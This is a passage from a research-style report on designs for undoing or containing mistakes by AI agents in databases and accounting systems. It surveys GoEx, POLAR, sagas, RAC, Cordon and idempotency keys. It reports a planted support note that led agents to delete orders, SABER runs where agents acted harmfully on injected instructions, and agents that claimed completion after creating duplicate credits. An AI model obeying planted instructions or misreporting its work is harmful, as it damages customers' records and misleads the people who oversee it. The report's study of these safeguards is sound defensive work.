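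The last hypothesis was that agents would follow the planted support note about equally often on every engine. The results did not support this, mostly because agents on some engines never managed to read the note. On PostgreSQL, MySQL, SQLite and ClickHouse, which all use SQL, agents that read the note deleted the orders 35 to 48 percent of the time. Frontier models now resist planted instructions far better, so this rate probably doesn't apply to them.

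### Larger models in other tests

All six models ran in compressed form on one laptop. Four had between 8 and 12 billion parameters. The other two, which ran fewer trials, were a 4-billion-parameter Qwen and a newer Qwen with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time. The newer Qwen was much better at using MongoDB and Valkey but lost protected data slightly more often overall, in 12.7 percent of trials versus 10.8 percent for Qwen3.5-9B. That difference means little because each task was run with only one seed.

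*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, some of them much larger, as coding agents in 716 small software projects. Some projects contained planted instructions. Others offered a risky shortcut, or a warning in a file that made the user's request unsafe. Claude Opus 4.6 did something harmful in 54.7 percent of the runs in which it was able to act, GPT-5.4 in 63.9 percent and DeepSeek-R1 in 84.7 percent. The rate was 73.4 percent for the Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters, only a little better than the 78.6 percent for the one with 9 billion.

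These rates are not comparable with the 3 to 17 percent in the database experiment, because Hu and colleagues built every project around a hazard, counted dangerous commands and unsafe recommendations as well as harmful changes to the project, and did not test whether anyone could undo the damage. Their results do suggest that greater ability alone doesn't remove the problem. DeepSeek-V3.2 had fewer failures to act than the older V3 but caused harm more often, 79.6 percent of the time compared with 72.4 percent. Warnings in the files did little to restrain the models, which caused harm in 82.5 percent of the runs that included them. All of these models are at least several months old, and newer ones may cause harm less often.

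Repairing a real database fault is hard even for much stronger agents. In *DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), eight automated systems each attempted 106 repairs on running PostgreSQL databases. They fixed the fault in 19.6 percent of runs but passed safely in only 12.4 percent. The best system passed safely in 17.9 percent of its runs, compared with 93.4 percent for the human database administrator. In *DiagDBench* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, November 2026), GPT-6 Astra in a ReAct loop scored 56.24 out of 100 on a different set of deliberately difficult faults. That score combines the repair with the quality of the agent's report and does not measure lost data.

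### What carries over to a company's own agent

The database results that depend least on the model are about mechanisms such as permissions and snapshots. If an account has no permission to drop a table, the engine will reject the command from a frontier model just as it did from Granite. Cassandra takes its snapshot no matter who sends the command. The loss rates, however, depend on what these models did with these 12 tasks.

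The results also depend on how the test databases were set up. MySQL normally keeps a log of changes that can help rebuild lost data, but the researchers loaded the shop with that log turned off and cleared it before each trial. More data might have been recoverable on a real server with its full log. On Valkey, the researchers put production in the database where every connection starts. In 23 of the 57 Valkey trials with permanent loss, the agent sent a command meant for staging without switching databases first, and so wiped production. A different layout would have prevented those losses.

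The people who ran the study also make LibreDB Studio, a database tool, and sell a related product. They disclosed this in advance and published the records of every trial. They left a planned human audit of the scoring program out of the results because they had not documented the audit well enough, so the program's verdicts have no independent human check.

The shop was small and ran on single machines. It had no other users, so nobody was entering new orders while the agent worked, which makes restoring a backup look easier than it would be in a company. The main outcome would also miss a second credit note, the most important mistake in the double-billing case, because the note adds a record without changing any protected ones. Restoring the database to its state before that note would also erase every genuine entry posted since.

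## Undo, compensation and damage limits: designs and their guarantees

If a system records how to reverse each action, one wrong credit note can be undone without restoring the whole database. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEx*, built the Gorilla Execution Engine around this idea. They argue that a person now usually approves a model's output before it runs, which means reading code or a list of calls and predicting the effect. Checking the result is often much easier. A clerk who sees a customer's new balance may know at once that it is wrong, but may not know what a particular argument in a call would do. GoEx therefore runs the action first and lets the person keep it or undo it.

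To undo a web request, GoEx looks up the reverse call in a table, which developers can fill in beforehand. If they haven't, a model proposes the reverse call and GoEx records whether it worked, so the model should be wrong about each API at most once. Even a correctly matched call does not always undo the original. For example, "delete Slack message" reverses "send Slack message" only if it deletes the right number of messages.

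For databases, GoEx can either hold the transaction open until the user decides or make the change at once and rely on a model-written command to reverse it. Holding the transaction open guarantees a clean rollback but may keep other users waiting. With the second option, GoEx first tries the reversal command on a small imitation of the database. Because keeping every earlier version takes a lot of resources, the design has commit points, after which a group of changes becomes permanent.

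Some actions, such as sending an email, have no undo. For these, GoEx uses damage confinement, which limits in advance what the agent can reach. The implementation searches the user's request for the name of a service and releases only that service's credentials. A request to send a Slack message releases the Slack key but not the bank's. This would achieve little within the accounting system, where one key opens every customer's account. GoEx also keeps real keys out of the model's input by substituting symbolic credentials, such as a dummy key. This protects the real key from the company that hosts the model, but the model can still output a harmful call, which GoEx will make with the real key.

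Patil and colleagues present a design with working code but don't measure how often its undo operations succeed. Undo mechanisms are still rare. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) coded 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks and found that 27 (6 percent) expose any rollback mechanism. Their count combines restoring an agent's own memory, compensating for a half-finished workflow, and undoing an effect on the outside world, and they consider the last of these even rarer.

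### When the check has to come first

Checking an action after it runs works only if the action is reversible and somebody notices the error in time. Patil and colleagues concede that this approach doesn't suit every task. They would rather judge a cake by tasting it than by reading its recipe, but for an audit report they might prefer to check the process. Accounting is closer to the audit report, because a customer may have deducted a wrong credit note from a payment before anyone spots the error.

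In the double-billing case, the natural place for approval is the posting step. The agent can create drafts freely, and a clerk can inspect the actual document before it is posted. Patil and colleagues suggest a similar "dry run" for APIs in general, in which the service shows what a call would do without doing it. This gives the clerk most of the benefit of seeing the result, without the risk.

Approving calls one at a time can miss a harmful combination. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that the check should cover the planned sequence of calls before any of them runs, and that it can do more than approve or reject. It could also narrow the agent's permissions, change one of a call's arguments or refer the case to a person.

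Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, automated one kind of prior check. Their software looks for a way to reverse each proposed write and scores it:

| Kind of action | Score |
|---|---|
| An exact reverse exists | w |
| A reverse exists under a condition | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Compensation is possible at some loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| The action uses something up or has an outside effect | 0 |

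Here w is a person's confidence in the entry, between 0 and 1. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks anything below 0.80. If someone assigns a confidence of 0.95 to posting a credit note, and a loss of 0.1 for the extra entry it leaves in the books, the step scores 0.855 and passes. Adding an email to the customer lowers the sequence's score to 0, so POLAR blocks it.

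Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks. Task reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. On the airline tasks, the four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18, while the two stronger ones scored lower. In retail, GPT-OSS-120B's reward fell from 0.455 to 0.213, probably because POLAR blocked legitimate requests, including 150 calls to return delivered goods.

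The airline gains may have little to do with reversibility. When the researchers limited POLAR to exact reverses, of which the airline had none, it became close to a ban on all writes, and the gain was 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full method. Nobody labelled the blocked calls as harmful or harmless, so the rewards don't show how much damage POLAR prevented. The reversibility score also doesn't measure whether an action is correct, since a credit against the genuine invoice gets the same score as a credit against the duplicate.

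### Sagas and compensating steps

A long job across several systems can't run as one database transaction, because that would keep all of them locked until it finished. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed a way round this in 1987, which they called a saga. They split the job into small transactions, each complete in itself, and gave every step T a compensating step C. If the third step fails, the software compensates for the first two in reverse order:

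```
T1 → T2 → T3 fails → C2 → C1
```

Say the customer has already paid invoice 1042. T1 posts a credit note, T2 refunds the money and T3 closes the complaint. If the bank rejects the refund and the company abandons the correction, C1 posts a charge that offsets the credit note.

The balance is then what it was before, but the books hold two extra entries, and the customer may already have received a notice of the credit. A compensating step is also an ordinary write that can fail, and it needs its own permission. An account that may issue credits but not charges could not carry out C1, even though that restriction seems a sensible use of least privilege.

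*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) adds sagas to agents whose steps aren't known in advance. RAC sits between the agent and its tools and logs every call. If a call fails for a reason that looks temporary, RAC retries it. If the failure persists, it uses a model to suggest an alternative tool. If that fails, it works backwards through the log, compensating for each call, and adds a summary to the agent's input. The developer or an annotation in the tool's MCP description specifies which action compensates for which, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". If neither does, RAC uses a model to infer the compensating action.

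The researchers wrote three tasks with failures that the prompt doesn't mention, and ran each three times with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They compared RAC with a plain ReAct agent, the same agent with recovery instructions, and SagaLLM, an earlier system that plans the whole job and its compensations at the start.

| Successful runs out of three | Plain agent | With recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
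|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines fail temporarily | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Machines fail permanently | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Third of three flight bookings fails | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The flight task is the main test of compensation, because the agent must cancel two successful bookings. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, every method, including RAC, failed the task in all three runs. Three runs are too few to rank the methods, but they show that RAC does not guarantee success.

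RAC did well on a larger set of simulated customer-service tasks. In telecom, it fully completed 99 percent, compared with 1 percent for the plain agent and 2 percent for SagaLLM, which both mostly abstained. Perera and colleagues also report that RAC used much less time and far fewer tokens than SagaLLM on complex problems, although in telecom it used more tokens, 176,000 against 100,000. The comparison with SagaLLM needs some caution because its published code did not run and they had to repair it.

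Two of RAC's rules would be risky in accounting. First, if RAC finds no compensating step for a tool, it assumes the tool has no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this rule so that harmless operations such as printing would not raise errors, but a credit note with no registered compensating step would stay in the books after a "complete" rollback. Second, RAC retries after a temporary error, and the published procedure does not check whether the first request took effect.

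### Holding effects back

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a transactional runtime that aims to make compensation unnecessary. It treats an agent's task as one transaction, so no changes take effect until the whole task has passed inspection. Until then, the runtime keeps edits to local files in a shadow copy, which the agent can read as though the changes had been made, and holds messages and requests to other systems in an outbox. It also records which results each later action drew on, so it can detect that a harmless-looking summary contains a password from a log the agent read earlier.

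The commit rule sets out what must be true before anything leaves the shadow copy or the outbox:

```
commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C_t) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)
```

Cordon requires a transaction to be valid under the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the company's policy. Its outside effects must still be waiting in the outbox, and its local writes and deletions must be recoverable. If the transaction fails validation, Cordon discards the shadow copy and cancels the outbox.

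The researchers built 45 risky workflows, including leaked secrets and mass deletions. An unprotected agent caused the harmful effect in all 45. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. But Cordon's own developers designed these workflows, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle risks they didn't think of. On two sets of ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it. When a user approved everything, the average risky workflow took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6.

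In 15 trials, Cordon rolled back local files in a median of 4 milliseconds and left nothing behind, and the agent could resume its work every time. Restoring files with Git, the usual version-control program, left a median of 73 differences and never passed the same check. With an added cleanup command, Git passed in 12 of 15 trials.

In the billing job, however, everything important is an outside effect. Cordon can hold back the credit note, but once it releases the request, it can only record what it sent and leave any reversal to compensation. Holding calls back also breaks jobs whose next step needs a reply. While "create credit note" waits in the outbox, the accounting system has not issued a number, so the agent has nothing to post. Someone would have to combine both steps into one operation.

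The customer might also pay invoice 1042 just after Cordon validates the job but before the accounting system records the credit. Only the accounting system can prevent the credit in that case, by accepting a request of the form "credit this invoice if it is still unpaid" and testing the condition as it writes.

### The credit note that timed out

If the agent sends a request to credit invoice 1042 and gets no reply, it can't tell what happened. The request may never have arrived, the system may have created the credit note but the reply was lost, or the request may still be in a queue and run a minute later.

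With an idempotency key, the accounting system can recognize a retry and return the first result instead of creating another credit note. The number of credits the customer ends up with depends on the method:

| What happened to the first request | Retry without a key | Look it up, retry if absent | Retry with the same key |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never arrived | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It succeeded and the reply got lost | 2 | 1 | 1 |
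| It is still in the queue | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Looking first can still lead to the surprising 2 in the middle column, and Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that no amount of looking solves this case. Suppose an agent always finishes the job within time T when the first request never arrived, which requires sending a second request. Now suppose the first request is only slow and runs after a delay δ, and that new records take up to λ to appear in searches. If δ is longer than T + λ, the agent gets exactly the same information as if the first request had been lost, so it sends the second request and both take effect.

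Waiting helps if the vendor documents a maximum processing delay Δ, though few do. With that figure, the agent can wait for Δ + λ before it checks, where λ is the lag of the search index. If Δ is 90 seconds and λ is 120 seconds, it would wait three and a half minutes.

Li measured how often agents create duplicates in six simulated services, using nine recent models and almost 26,000 runs. When the request had succeeded and only the reply was lost, frontier models instructed to act exactly once created a duplicate in 0.5 percent of runs, because they checked whether the request had gone through before retrying. The rate for the same models was 56 percent when the request was still in progress. In 90 percent of all runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

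Newer models are better at avoiding duplicates but far from safe. *RetryBench* (2026) cites Li's duplicate rates for late requests, which were 65 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 25 percent for GPT-6 Astra. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key produced a duplicate.

Offering keys on every write lowered Li's overall duplicate rate from 28 to 4 percent. Agents attached them in 98 percent of runs without any other change. In the remaining duplicates, the agent had left the key off the first attempt or changed it for the second. This is a reason for the harness to create the key, save it before the first attempt and reuse it after a crash. The key should identify the business event, such as the complaint and the invoice together. A new key for each attempt gives no protection, and a key made only from the customer and the amount could suppress a second credit that the customer is owed.

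These protections depend on the receiving system. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran 12 business workflows with two small Llama models and cut off the reply after a successful write. Simple retries caused duplicates in 53 percent of trials. Attaching idempotency keys to every write lowered this only to 45 percent, because just three of the 12 systems honoured them. Those three systems had no duplicates, while all 400 trials on five systems with no protection produced one.

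Three others avoided duplicates without keys, because a repeat only overwrote the same value or the database rejected a second copy. An older accounting package may similarly reject a second credit note with the same external reference, in which case the company can use that field as a key.

### What the agent's side can't repair

An agent can still make mistakes when a system has idempotency keys and a search function. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, set out what an agent can conclude from each reply. A search may correctly find no credit note while the request to create one is still on its way. A reply of "already processed" proves that the request ran once, but somebody may have reversed the credit since. Keys also expire and then no longer prevent duplicates, so an agent that resumes an old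 job can't assume that its retry is safe.

The agent's own log proves what the agent sent, but it can't make the other system ignore a repeated request or cancel one it has accepted. Sending a compensating charge "to be safe" would bill the customer for nothing if the credit note never existed, and the charge may itself time out.

Zhu and colleagues keep a list of every situation that fits the evidence so far and forbid any action that would do harm in even one of them, however unlikely. In 37 simulated cases, four methods that followed this rule each completed 28 safely, handed six to a person and left three unresolved. An elaborate planner did no better than simple rules and took 9.5 seconds of computing in total, compared with 0.14 seconds for the rules.

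Under the same rule, two small open language models safely completed 9 of 58 cases when they had only the evidence, and 30 of 58 when the planner also recommended each next step. The rule blocked 317 unsafe proposals with the evidence alone and 123 with the recommendations added. In every case the software had a complete list of the ways the other system might behave, which a company rarely has for a twenty-year-old accounting package.

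Suppose that package supports neither keys nor lookup. After a timeout, the agent has no safe way to finish the job, because retrying may credit the customer twice and stopping may leave them with nothing. Stopping is usually the less harmful mistake, since a customer who is still overcharged will complain again, while one with two credits may not. The agent should leave the complaint open, mark the credit as "outcome unknown" and pass the case to somebody who can inspect the ledger. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) applies the same principle after a crash. The software reopens the job but does not resend a request whose outcome it can't establish.

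If an old system has no way to look up a request, the company can sometimes build one. Many old systems have a free-text field and a nightly export, so the harness can write a unique reference into the field and search for it in the next export. If the system finishes or rejects every request by morning, the harness can wait overnight and safely retry if the reference is missing. If requests can stay pending longer, a missing reference doesn't prove that the request failed, which is also true of any other search.

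### When others have already used the wrong record

An agent credits invoice 1041 by mistake on Monday. On Tuesday the customer deducts the credit from a payment, and on Wednesday an accountant includes it in a tax return. Each design guarantees something narrower than putting all this right:

| Design | What it guarantees | What the receiving system must provide | If others have already acted |
|---|---|---|---|
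| GoEx, open transaction | A clean rollback before commit | Transactions that can stay open | Normally they can't, because the change is not final |
| GoEx, reverse call | Nothing firm, unless a developer has verified the pair | A reverse operation and permission to use it | Their later changes remain and may no longer make sense |
| Sagas and RAC | An attempt to compensate for each logged step | A working compensating operation for every write | Their actions are not in the agent's log, so nobody reverses them |
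| Cordon | Rollback of local files, and no outside effect before validation | Nothing before release; afterwards, keys and compensation | Cordon keeps a record for whoever makes the correction |
| Idempotency key | One effect, however many retries | A memory of keys that outlasts the retries | No help, because a wrong credit note issued once is still wrong |

Holding the transaction open while a clerk decides is the best way to avoid the problem, but few companies could let an agent block their ledger for that long. Once the credit note is visible, an offsetting charge corrects the customer's balance without erasing anyone else's entries, but it doesn't correct the payment or the tax return.

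Zhu and colleagues' software won't compensate for a step while a later one still depends on it, and RAC reverses the dependent steps first. Each can account only for steps it has a record of. The customer's payment appears in the accounting system, so a careful agent could look for it there before reversing anything. The tax return may exist only in another department's files, in which case the agent would have to tell the accountant.
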